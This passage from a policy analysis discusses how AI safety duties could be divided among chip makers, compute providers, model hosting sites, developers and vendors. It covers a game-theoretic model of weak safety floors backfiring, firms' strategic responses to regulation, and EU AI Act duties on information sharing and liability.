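Customers would also need a way to appeal. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how US agencies have made private firms inspect and punish other companies through their contracts. It warns that such a duty, if badly designed, creates "unaccountable authority". A cloud company that competes with its customers in AI might be especially tempted to abuse this power.

Heim and colleagues would also apply these duties to companies that train models in their own data centres, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling the work internal. But such a company would be checking itself, so a regulator would have to inspect its records.

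Few of these duties are law. Compute providers already have obligations about child sexual abuse material, personal data and terrorist content, and the EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. But the EU AI Act and the state frontier laws place their main duties on other actors in the network.

### Running a model instead of training one

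The attacker in Case B may never train a model. Suppose an attack takes 100 chip-hours, which would cost $200 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The attack would use about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/700,000 of a 10²⁶-operation training run. A cloud company that looked only for very large customers would miss the attacker.

Ansari argues that training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Small models such as o1-mini can make up for less training by using more computing on each answer, and companies can compress a capable model to fit on an ordinary computer. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computing when it runs. The legal thresholds Ansari reviews do not cover the computing a model uses when it runs.

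This is a strong objection to relying on training compute alone. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first filter, because a very large training run is a good reason to examine a model more closely. A regulator would then need other controls for when people run the model.

Ansari examined 20 such controls, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that 15 use technology already in commercial service. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 on a four-point scale, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on two. Being in commercial service means only that the basic technology exists, so a regulator might not be able to rely on it against someone determined to cheat.

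The controls performed much worse when Ansari considered who might try to get around them. They worked best when the company running the model cooperated and the user had low or moderate skill. None was adequate against a state-backed organisation that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning could also remove controls built into the model, though external controls, such as blocking a customer's account, could survive it.

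Identity checks are harder at this stage too. A training customer may sign one large contract, whereas software can send a model thousands of small requests a minute. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts. If a provider investigated any account that sent 100 suspicious requests a day, 50 accounts sending 20 each could make 1,000 requests without triggering an investigation. Providers could look for shared payment details or similar requests across accounts, but they would have to collect more information about every customer.

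That makes privacy a more serious objection here than for training. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme mainly concerns a few companies doing very large amounts of computing, and that billing records reveal little about private individuals. This is a good answer for training runs but less convincing for individual requests, which may contain medical questions or a company's secret plans. A reasonable compromise would be to let providers keep basic account records for everyone but require strong evidence before anyone reads the requests.

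Open-weight models are the hardest case because people can run them on many different machines. An attacker who owns a suitable computer does not need a cloud company. Compute providers would still matter for larger operations. If one copy of a model needed eight chips, running 1,000 copies would take 8,000 chips and cost $16,000 an hour to rent. A provider could probably notice work on that scale, but might not be able to tell it from a popular chatbot without seeing the requests.

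### What a hosting site can check and remove

A site such as Hugging Face holds the parameters of the models it hosts, so it can examine a model without asking the developer for access. It can easily find exact copies of a known dangerous model by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the site would also need a tool like modelDNA to look for modified versions.

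The site could also verify who uploaded a model and require documentation. For the most capable models, it could ask for proof that the developer had run any tests required by law. Checking for proof would be cheaper than repeating the tests and would make it harder for a developer to ignore its duties.

Testing every model would be wasteful. At $50 each, basic tests of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models in the earlier audit would cost $96 million. Testing only the 7.7% with at least one "like" would cost about $7.4 million. But popularity is a poor measure of danger, so the site should also test very capable models and models known to be derived from dangerous ones.

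Legislators should avoid exposing a site to more liability because it tries to check what users upload. Zittrain describes two American cases about online defamation. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the material. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a publisher, with stricter liability, because Prodigy screened what users posted. That gave online services a reason to stop screening, and Congress replaced the rule in 1996. A law for hosting sites could avoid the same problem by requiring specific checks from all large sites and protecting those that carried them out properly from liability.

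The site would also need a procedure for removing dangerous models after someone reported them. It could delete its own copies, suspend the uploader's account and look for other versions on the site. But competitors might make false reports, so the uploader should have a chance to respond. In an emergency, the site could block downloads while it investigated.

A model-hosting site could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. If a model had 10,000 downloads a day and the site took three days to remove it, up to 30,000 copies would remain, and anyone who had one could upload it elsewhere. For very capable new models, a three-day review before publication would be far more useful than a promise to remove them within three days.

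Removing a central supplier may not solve the problem either. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people share copyrighted music and films. Zittrain notes that the decision had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software. Users already had the programs, and newer ones did not need a central service.

Zittrain expected governments to respond to such cases by asking programmers to keep the ability to change or disable their software after someone had obtained it. This would be difficult for open-weight models, because the parameters are a file of numbers that different programs can run, and an attacker could choose a program that the developer couldn't change or disable. A working system of this kind would give whoever controlled it considerable power over other people's computers.

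### Which gatekeeper could stop the attacker

In Case B, the answer depends on how the attacker obtains the model.

| Attacker's method | Chip maker | Compute provider | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a powerful new model | Refuse to supply enough chips | Detect the training run and stop it | No role |
| Steal a developer's model | Little it can do | Protect the servers that hold the model | Remove any copy posted on the site |
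| Download an open-weight model and rent chips | Little it can do | Check identity, keep records, close the account after a warning | Review the model before publication |
| Download an open-weight model and use an existing computer | Little it can do | No role | Review the model before publication |
| Send requests to a developer's own service | No role | Usually cannot see the requests | No role |

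Training a new model is probably the least attractive method for a criminal because it takes a lot of money and time. It is more realistic for a hostile government, but a government may have its own chips and data centres. The duties that compute providers can carry out most reliably would therefore be most useful against a rare kind of attacker, and only if that attacker needed to rent computing power.

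The first publication of an open-weight model is the most important moment for a criminal who wants to use it. The developer should have tested the model by then, and a hosting site could confirm this before allowing downloads. But a developer can publish the model on its own website, so the law would have to make the developer responsible for testing and use the hosting site only as an extra check.

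If the attacker uses a developer's own service, the developer is the best gatekeeper because it can see the requests and close the account. A cloud company that hosts the service could cut off the developer, but that would also stop every legitimate customer from using the model. It would make more sense for the cloud company to pass any warning to the developer and let the developer deal with the user.

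## Predicting how firms will respond to the rules

Firms do some safety work even when the law doesn't require it, contrary to the assumption in the earlier example of one developer and 200 deployers. They may do less of this work once the law makes another firm responsible. They may also redesign a model to escape a rule, leave a market, or persuade legislators to change the law. These responses can make a rule more or less effective, and can even leave the final product less safe than it would have been without the rule.

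### A game between a developer and a specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) uses a mathematical game to show how this can happen. The players are a developer and a specialist (a modifier or integrator, such as the vendor in Case A).

The regulator first announces minimum safety levels, called floors. The developer then decides how safe to make its model. The specialist can add more safety while turning the model into a product, and the two firms share the revenue. If either firm walks away, there is no product and both get nothing.

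In the version of the game that deals only with safety, the firms' gains are

U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>² for the developer, and

U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)² for the specialist.

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the safety of the developer's model, β<sub>1</sub> is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are squared, each improvement costs more than the last. A floor on the developer is a minimum for β<sub>0</sub>, and a floor on the specialist is a minimum for β<sub>1</sub>, so any safety the developer supplies counts towards the specialist's floor.

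In the basic case r, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Solving the game starts with the specialist, which moves last. Adding an amount x brings it x/2 in revenue and costs x², so its best choice is 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer anticipates this. Its own work brings it β<sub>0</sub>/2 in revenue and costs β<sub>0</sub>², so it also adds 0.25. With no rule, the product's safety is 0.5, and each firm gains 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

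Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 on the specialist alone. Although the product already reaches 0.5, this floor lowers its safety to 0.4, because the developer stops investing in safety. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4. That costs the specialist 0.16 and brings it 0.2, so it gains 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The developer gets 0.2 without investing, more than the 0.1875 it had before.

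Without the floor, this would be a bad plan for the developer, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the developer would gain 0.125.

If the floor is θ, a developer that adds nothing gains θ/2, so it switches to adding nothing once θ/2 exceeds 0.1875, which happens when θ is above 0.375. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires by making the product less safe, and the loss is largest just above 0.375, at about a quarter of the product's safety. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot backfire in this way, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as before.

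In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this with food safety. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

### Floors on both firms

The table shows the basic case under several rules. The first, second and last rows use combinations discussed above or in the paper, and the others follow from the same formulas.

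| Floor on the developer | Floor on the product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
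| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. An agreement alone would not achieve this. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would gain 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it added the promised 0.5. Breaking the promise would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it would never add the 0.5. The floors work as a commitment device, because each firm can invest knowing that the other must do so too.

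A contract might achieve the same thing as a legal floor. In the game, the firms can agree only on how to divide revenue, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of contract could work differently. A large developer and a large software company could write minimum safety levels into their agreement. A small vendor would find it harder to negotiate such terms, or to prove in court that the developer had broken them, so a legal floor would probably help it more.

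A floor on the developer alone does not backfire in this game. The specialist does best by adding 0.25 whatever the developer contributes, so raising the developer's contribution from 0.25 to 0.4 raises the product's safety by the same 0.15. But if the floor is above about 0.68, the developer loses money and withdraws, so a rule on the developer alone can raise safety only to about 0.93 in the basic case.

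A strict floor on the specialist alone can reach 1, but the developer then adds only enough to stop the specialist from leaving, and takes all the profit. This gives developers a financial reason to argue that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. They might be right about a particular harm, but a regulator should know that they could profit from such a rule.

The third row shows that a token duty on the developer may not be enough. In the basic case, a developer floor of 0.25 would rule out backfiring at any product floor. The developer would add that amount without a rule, so the law would only have to stop it from doing less.

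A regulator that began with a low product floor and raised it gradually to 1 would pass through the range from 0.375 to 0.5, where the rule makes products less safe. It could avoid this by setting the developer's floor at the start.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only game, at least one weak floor on the specialist will backfire if costs are quadratic, safety brings in revenue, and each firm gets some share of that revenue. A weak floor is one below the level the product would reach without a rule. The damage may be small. In the paper's example, where the firms bargain over their shares, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety by only 0.01.

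The range of floors that backfire depends on how the firms divide the revenue. In the basic case, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire if the developer receives 20%, but the range starts at about 0.30 if it receives 80%. A developer with a larger share does more of the safety work when there is no rule, so it has more to withdraw.

The number of customers matters for the same reason. Suppose the developer supplies four identical specialists instead of one and gets half the revenue from each product. With no rule, it would contribute 1, because the same work earns revenue from four products, and each product would reach 1.25. A floor of 0.8 on the products would lead it to cut its contribution to about 0.17, and all four products would fall to 0.8. A developer's reaction to downstream rules may therefore do the most damage when many firms share its model.

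The fuller game adds performance, which firms also pay for and earn money from. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the specialist can backfire here too, provided that for each firm

c<sub>αβ</sub> < min(√(c<sub>αα</sub>c<sub>ββ</sub>), c<sub>αα</sub>r<sub>β</sub>/r<sub>α</sub>, c<sub>ββ</sub>r<sub>α</sub>/r<sub>β</sub>).

The letters α and β stand for performance and safety, so r<sub>α</sub> is the revenue from performance and c<sub>ββ</sub> sets the cost of safety. The term c<sub>αβ</sub> measures how work on one affects the cost of the other. It is positive if the cost rises, negative if it falls, and zero if it doesn't change. The condition ensures that, without a rule, both firms would invest in safety as well as performance. It allows only limited conflict between the two goals.

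The proof that suitable floors on both firms benefit both of them also assumes that safety and performance do not reinforce each other too strongly. If they do, the market may already reward the firms for investing in both.

This condition makes backfiring less of a worry in Case B. Customers of a hiring tool may pay more if it makes fewer mistakes, but the hospital an attacker targets may not be a customer of the model's developer. If nobody pays the developer to prevent attacks, it may do little about them without a rule. If the firms would add no safety without a floor, imposing one cannot make the product less safe.

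### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that everyone knows exactly how safe the model is and that firms always obey the floors. A real developer might doubt that its customers will comply, which would give it less reason to leave the work to them. The game also has no liability, so nobody pays compensation after an accident. The gains in the table are the firms' profits and exclude harm to job applicants or anyone else outside the deal.

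There is only one developer, so the specialist cannot switch to another. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist gains 0.04 from a developer that adds nothing but would gain 0.1875 from a rival that added 0.25 on the same terms. Competition might prevent the rule from backfiring if vendors could measure the difference and switch easily. Otherwise, the developer that cut its safety work might keep its customers.

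The specialist also never makes the model less safe, although fine-tuning often weakens safeguards in practice. Suppose modification destroyed half the safety the developer supplied. In the basic case, the product would reach a safety level of only about 0.31 with no rule, and only floors between 0.28 and 0.31 would backfire. Downstream rules would then be less likely to backfire, but mainly because the developer's work would do less good even without a rule.

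Fast Company Middle East cites no evidence that a real AI law has backfired, and Laufer says in the article that the model does not measure any existing law. Colorado's law resembles a floor on the specialist alone, because it places duties on hiring vendors and employers and probably none on the developer of the underlying AI model. But unlike the floor in Laufer's model, it mainly requires documents, notices and explanations. These don't guarantee that a vendor will repair an unsafe AI model, so the developer would be taking a risk if it cut back on safety.

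### Staying under a threshold or moving abroad

A developer can also respond by changing which rules apply to it. Suppose it planned to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Cutting the training by a tenth would bring the model under the threshold, probably with little loss of performance. If the smaller model were less dangerous, the rule would have done some good. But the developer could make up the difference by using more computing power on each answer, which would leave the public with much the same risk and fewer safeguards.

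The incentives suggest that firms will keep some models just below the size threshold for the heavy duties, and a regulator could test this. Suppose 15 new models are close to the threshold and 12 of them are just below it. If a model were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more would be below it only about 2% of the time. The regulator should also check how models were distributed before the rule, since small models are more common than large ones. Both checks require data on models below the threshold, so a basic reporting duty would have to start lower than the heavy duties.

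Moving abroad is less attractive when a law applies to everyone who sells in a market. A developer cannot escape the EU AI Act by moving its headquarters from Paris to London if it still wants European customers. Suppose its EU revenue is $5 billion a year, its profit margin is 20%, and compliance costs $50 million. Leaving the market would save $50 million but lose $1 billion of profit. A start-up with $200,000 of European sales might decide to leave.

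A developer might be able to escape rules on training or internal testing by doing that work in another country and selling the finished model at home. A legislature could reduce the incentive to move the work by requiring the same evidence of safety for any model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. That requirement would still not cover a model the developer used only inside its own company abroad.

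### Switching to foreign open-weight models

American firms can already replace US models with foreign ones they download and run themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China examined this in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

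IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

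This is good evidence that firms can switch but weak evidence that regulation makes them do so, because the committees attributed adoption to cost, customisation and performance. Three technology companies are also too few to show how common the practice is among hospitals or hiring vendors.

A modest compliance cost would probably add little to these motives. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spent $60 million a year on safety duties and passed the full cost on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.3%. Few customers would rebuild a product to avoid that increase. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and switching from an American model might take just as long.

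A rule that takes a model off the market could have a much larger effect. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. This gave customers who had lost access another option, though the order of events does not show that they switched to it.

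Switching also makes the remaining risks harder to supervise. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that firms can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Since users may pay the developer nothing, a regulator that tracked sales would miss much of this use. Someone could also remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

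A domestic regulator can still reach the company that builds a foreign model into its product. In Case A, it could require the vendor to name the model and test the finished tool, wherever the model came from. If the foreign developer supplied no test results, the vendor would have to do more of the testing itself, which would make switching less attractive. These requirements would not affect the attacker in Case B, who would not register the model.

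The substitute may not stay cheap or available either. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees' chairmen want the United States to develop open-weight models. These would give firms an alternative from developers subject to US law, although nobody could recall copies of them either.

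### Doing more with fewer chips

Chip export controls give affected companies a reason to use computing more efficiently. Suppose a developer can buy only a quarter of the chips it wants, but finds a way to train the same model with a quarter of the operations. The controls would have delayed the developer but not stopped it. If the developer published its method, others with plenty of chips could use it too.

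The same discovery could weaken other laws. A model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would now take 5 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Export controls in one jurisdiction could therefore make a compute threshold in another less useful, even if neither legislature considered the other's rules.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. Chinese models' progress gives their argument some support. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five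 months earlier.

Efficiency should not get all the credit for this. The committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities, and that some receive subsidised computing. The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have advanced even faster with more chips. To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know how much computing each model took and where its training data came from.

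### Costs that favour large firms

Many compliance costs are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. Suppose a rule requires every hiring-tool vendor to spend $1 million a year on testing and documentation. One vendor has $40 million in revenue, six others have $10 million each, and all have an 8% profit margin before the rule. The rule cuts the large vendor's annual profit from $3.2 million to $2.2 million and turns each small vendor's $800,000 profit into a $200,000 loss.

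If three of the small vendors closed and their customers moved to the remaining vendors in proportion to each vendor's size, the large vendor's share would rise from 40% to 57% and the concentration index (HHI) from 0.22 to 0.39. The regulator would have fewer firms to inspect, but a mistake in the large vendor's tool would affect more applicants.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue more generally that firms usually invest too little in innovation, and that overly strict AI rules make this worse and discourage experiments. The warning is reasonable, but a legislator cannot tell from it how strict is too strict. In the game, the floors on both firms raise profits as well as safety, while the weak floor on the specialist cuts the smaller firm's gain by almost four-fifths. Where a duty is placed can therefore matter as much to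 small firms as how strict it is.

A regulator could lower the cost by providing a shared test, or by requiring developers to supply results that every vendor can reuse. If a shared test reduced the cost to $300,000, the small vendors in the example would each keep a profit of $500,000. Exempting them completely would be cheaper still, but it would leave their applicants unprotected and give each firm a reason not to grow past the limit.

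### Lobbying by the firms under regulation

Concentrating duties on a few developers also gives those developers a strong common interest in weakening the rules. Suppose a law costs six developers $10 million a year each and is worth $2 a year to each of 60 million people. The law's total benefits are twice its total costs, but each developer could justify spending millions of dollars to defeat it, while hardly anyone else would put much effort into defending it for $2 a year.

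The history of the state frontier laws fits this pattern. Facing opposition, California's legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped audits, and New York's dropped audits too. Opponents can therefore change who a law covers and what it requires. These changes did not necessarily all make the laws worse, because companies sometimes point out real problems in a draft.

Firms may also lobby for regulation. In the game, the floors on both firms make both better off, so a developer could sincerely support them. But it would gain even more from a strict floor on specialists alone. A legislator who hears a developer call for rules should therefore ask which firms the rules would cover, and get advice from people who work for neither side.

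In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens suggests that weak rules might make stronger ones seem more acceptable later, or might reduce demand for them because people think the problem is solved. Dickens finds the evidence unclear, so it is risky for a legislature to pass a rule it knows is too weak and hope that a later one will fix it.

### Acting before all the evidence is in

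Nobody can predict all these responses, so regulators need a way to notice them and adjust. Kolt and colleagues draw on the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and a small change can have large effects. They recommend that regulators be able to intervene early and on a large scale, that institutions adapt to new information, and that risk thresholds for action account for how quickly harm can spread.

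Regulators often wait for better evidence before they act. Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for a strong measure can weaken while regulators wait. Closing a border, for example, does more to contain a disease before it has spread, when officials know least about it. Companies that oppose a rule can also exploit demands for more evidence to delay it.

Acting early can cost less than waiting for proof. Suppose a general-purpose model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Ten products use the model now, the number doubles every month, and repairing each product would cost $10,000. Extra safeguards today would cost $200,000 and prevent the flaw from spreading to more products. If the regulator waits six months for proof and the flaw is real, 640 products will need repairs costing $6.4 million in total. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $640,000, compared with about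 $210,000 for acting now, including the expected cost of repairing the first ten products.

If only ten products were added each month, there would be 70 after six months and the expected cost of waiting would be $70,000, so the regulator should wait. This is why Kolt and colleagues would consider how connected a system is before taking precautions. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before a harm is certain, say it sacrifices too many of the benefits of new technology. That objection is strongest where harm spreads slowly and people can reverse it.

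### Deciding in advance when to review a rule

Many AI rules already allow for changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document", and the European Commission can amend parts of the AI Act without a new law. But Kolt and colleagues observe that such provisions do not specify what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would need to learn before adding a use to its high-risk list.

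They see some advantage in this, because a detailed rule cannot anticipate every case. A regulator could keep that freedom and still avoid endless delay by setting triggers that require it to review a rule but don't decide the result in advance. The numbers below are only examples.

| Response to watch for | Trigger for a review | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do less safety work | General-purpose models fail 10% more of a fixed set of tests than before the rule | Add or raise a floor on developers |
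| Developers stay just under a threshold | 12 of the 15 new models nearest the line are below it | Test some of the models below the line |
| Vendors switch to developers outside the law's reach | These developers' share of hiring tools rises by 10 percentage points in a year | Strengthen vendors' duties to test and name models |
| Small vendors leave the market | Their number falls by a quarter in a year | Provide shared tests or simplify documents |
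| A model gains a dangerous skill | It completes an attack on a sealed test network in early red-teaming | Restrict its release until testing is complete |

The last trigger follows Kolt and colleagues' suggestion that policymakers may need to act on interim red-teaming results. A temporary restriction could expire after 60 days unless the regulator published reasons for extending it. This would limit the delay for the developer if the interim results turned out to be wrong.

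To detect backfiring, the regulator must measure the safety of the developer's model and the finished product separately, starting before the rule takes effect. In the basic case, a floor of 0.4 makes the specialist raise its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4. An inspector who checked only specialists would see 60% more safety work and might conclude that the rule had worked, although the product had become less safe.

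A fall in test scores could have other causes, such as a new kind of attack that affects every model. The regulator could compare products under the rule with similar products elsewhere, although this would work poorly if developers sold the same model everywhere. It should also keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, so that developers cannot train their models to answer them.

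The regulator needs enough staff to carry out the reviews and the legal power to act on its findings. If changing a floor requires a new statute, a trigger can only start another round of lobbying. A legislature could instead let the regulator adjust floors and thresholds within preset limits, and require legislative approval for changes beyond them. In the basic case, for example, the legislature could fix the developer's floor at 0.25 or more and let the regulator raise the product's floor from there.

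## Making the duties work together: information and liability

A firm can explain or repair a faulty AI system only if it can find the cause, and several companies usually hold pieces of the evidence. Suppose an investigator needs records from four firms, and each independently has an 80% chance of having kept its records and being willing to share them. The investigator would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting the complete set. A strict law that made one firm perfectly reliable would raise this only to 51%, while milder duties that brought all four to 95% would raise it to 81%.

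### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job in January 2028, a month after the EU's duties for hiring tools begin. The tool in Case A gives her 74 points, and the employer rejects her because its cutoff is 80. She suspects that the tool lowered her score because of a career break.

The employer, as the deployer, has to explain the decision to her. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives her no such right against the vendor or the developer. The employer can tell her the score and the cutoff, but it probably doesn't know why she got 74 points.

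| Evidence | Who normally holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the general-purpose model | Developer | Whether the model underrates people with career breaks |
| Fine-tuning data | Vendor | Whether past hiring decisions taught the tool to do so |
| Logs of requests to the model | Whoever runs the model | Which version and instructions produced the score |
| Logs of the hiring tool | Vendor, employer or both | What the tool read in her résumé |
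| Cutoff and other settings | Employer | Whether another setting would have got her an interview |

Even a firm with logs may be unable to reconstruct a decision. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, prompt or thresholds. Suppose the vendor switches to a newer model in February, and the employer runs the same résumé again in March and gets 82 points. Without a record of the versions, the employer can't tell whether the old model was at fault or someone changed another setting.

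### Getting documents to the firms that need them

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that plan to build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the Act. Developers must also keep fuller records, including test results, but they only have to show these to the authorities, on request. The vendor might therefore learn that the developer tested for bias without learning that people with career breaks scored six points lower.

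Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The vendor could then have to do most of the testing itself.

For high-risk systems only, the European Commission's *Article 25* adds a requirement that the vendor and its suppliers agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the vendor will get. In 2026 the EU amended the article to name AI models among the supplies it covers. EU parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

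Article 25 exempts many open-source suppliers but not those that supply general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model might therefore have no documentation duty under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with the vendor. It is hard to see how this would work if the vendor downloaded the model without contacting anyone.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of organising these agreements. The vendor could make one with every supplier, or each firm could collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Suppose 200 hiring vendors use the same company's agent platform, which relies on eight other models and data services. Separate contracts between every vendor and all nine suppliers would number 1,800, while passing information along the chain would require only 208.

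Schnurr prefers the chain, partly because some suppliers may be beyond the vendor's accountability horizon. But each firm may leave something out when it passes the information on. Schnurr would also apply the duty in Article 25 only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so the platform would have to help the vendors, but the platform's eight suppliers would not. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely doesn't cover these earlier links. A legislator could fill the gap by requiring the platform to obtain the necessary information from its suppliers before selling to hiring vendors.

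A developer should volunteer some information, because the vendor can't ask about a flaw it has never heard of. The developer should warn its customers when it discovers a bias or is about to replace a model. The vendor will have other questions that only it can think of, such as how the model treats a gap between jobs. Schnurr would let suppliers decline requests unconnected to a specific legal duty. That is reasonable for a developer with thousands of customers, provided it can't dismiss a difficult question as irrelevant.

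### Passing incident reports upstream

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires employers to report incidents first to the vendor and then to the authorities, and *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires vendors to report them to the authorities. Neither duty ensures that the developer hears about a problem in a hiring tool. Schnurr points out that Article 73 doesn't oblige suppliers to help investigate, so the vendor has to rely on whatever it agreed with them under Article 25. If three vendors use the same model and each receives four complaints about career breaks, each vendor might put them down to bad luck, but a developer that heard about all twelve would have good reason to investigate.

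Vendors should therefore have to pass on any complaint that might involve the underlying model. Schnurr suggests that the industry could also set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. It would need a standard format, because one vendor might report "low score" and another "age discrimination" for the same fault.

### Logs, privacy and trade secrets

The EU requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Schnurr says a vendor that uses a model through an API typically can't see the developer's logs. The most useful record may therefore be one that neither the vendor nor the employer has to keep. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many medium-sized companies also can't prove that their retention policies cover the AI system in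 question.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. If the applicant learns in August that the employer also rejected other people with career breaks, the employer may already have deleted the January logs. But keeping every résumé for years would expose thousands of people to the risk of a data breach. A better rule would be to keep the model version, settings and score longer than the résumé, and to stop deleting an applicant's records once that person complains.

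Privacy also limits what the employer can show her. She would need to compare her treatment with that of other applicants, but their résumés contain personal information. The employer could instead give her group statistics, such as interview rates for people with and without career breaks, as long as the groups were large enough that nobody could identify an individual.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because an investigator may need to see them. Article 25 expressly protects them when a provider has to help a firm that has turned the provider's AI system into a high-risk one. For the written agreements with suppliers, the protection comes from a recital, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, which says that suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets. A supplier could use this protection to withhold a lot of information.

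Schnurr proposes sorting information by sensitivity. Suppliers would publish general facts, share test results under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. For example, an independent tester could run 1,000 résumés through the developer's model and tell the vendor only the difference in scores. Article 25 currently provides no separate legal basis for showing information to a regulator or tester instead of the vendor, so the EU would need to clarify when doing so would satisfy the supplier's duty.

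### How contracts can undo the regulator's choice

Firms can decide by contract which of them ultimately bears a cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) describes a business that builds on another company's model as the "squeezed middle". Its customers may demand protections that it can't get from the model's developer.

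Suppose a bias that the developer could easily have corrected leads to $3 million in claims against employers. To win their business, the vendor promised to indemnify them in full. The developer's standard terms cap its liability to the vendor at one year's fees, which come to $100,000. The vendor pays $3 million and recovers $100,000, so the developer bears one-thirtieth of the cost. Even if the regulator has identified the developer as the least-cost avoider, the contracts leave the developer little financial reason to correct the bias.

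Indemnities can also improve incentives. If the vendor caused the bias by fine-tuning the model on unfair hiring decisions, its promise to pay the employers puts the cost on the firm that could have prevented the bias. But a stronger party may use its contract terms to pass on the cost of faults that only it can correct.

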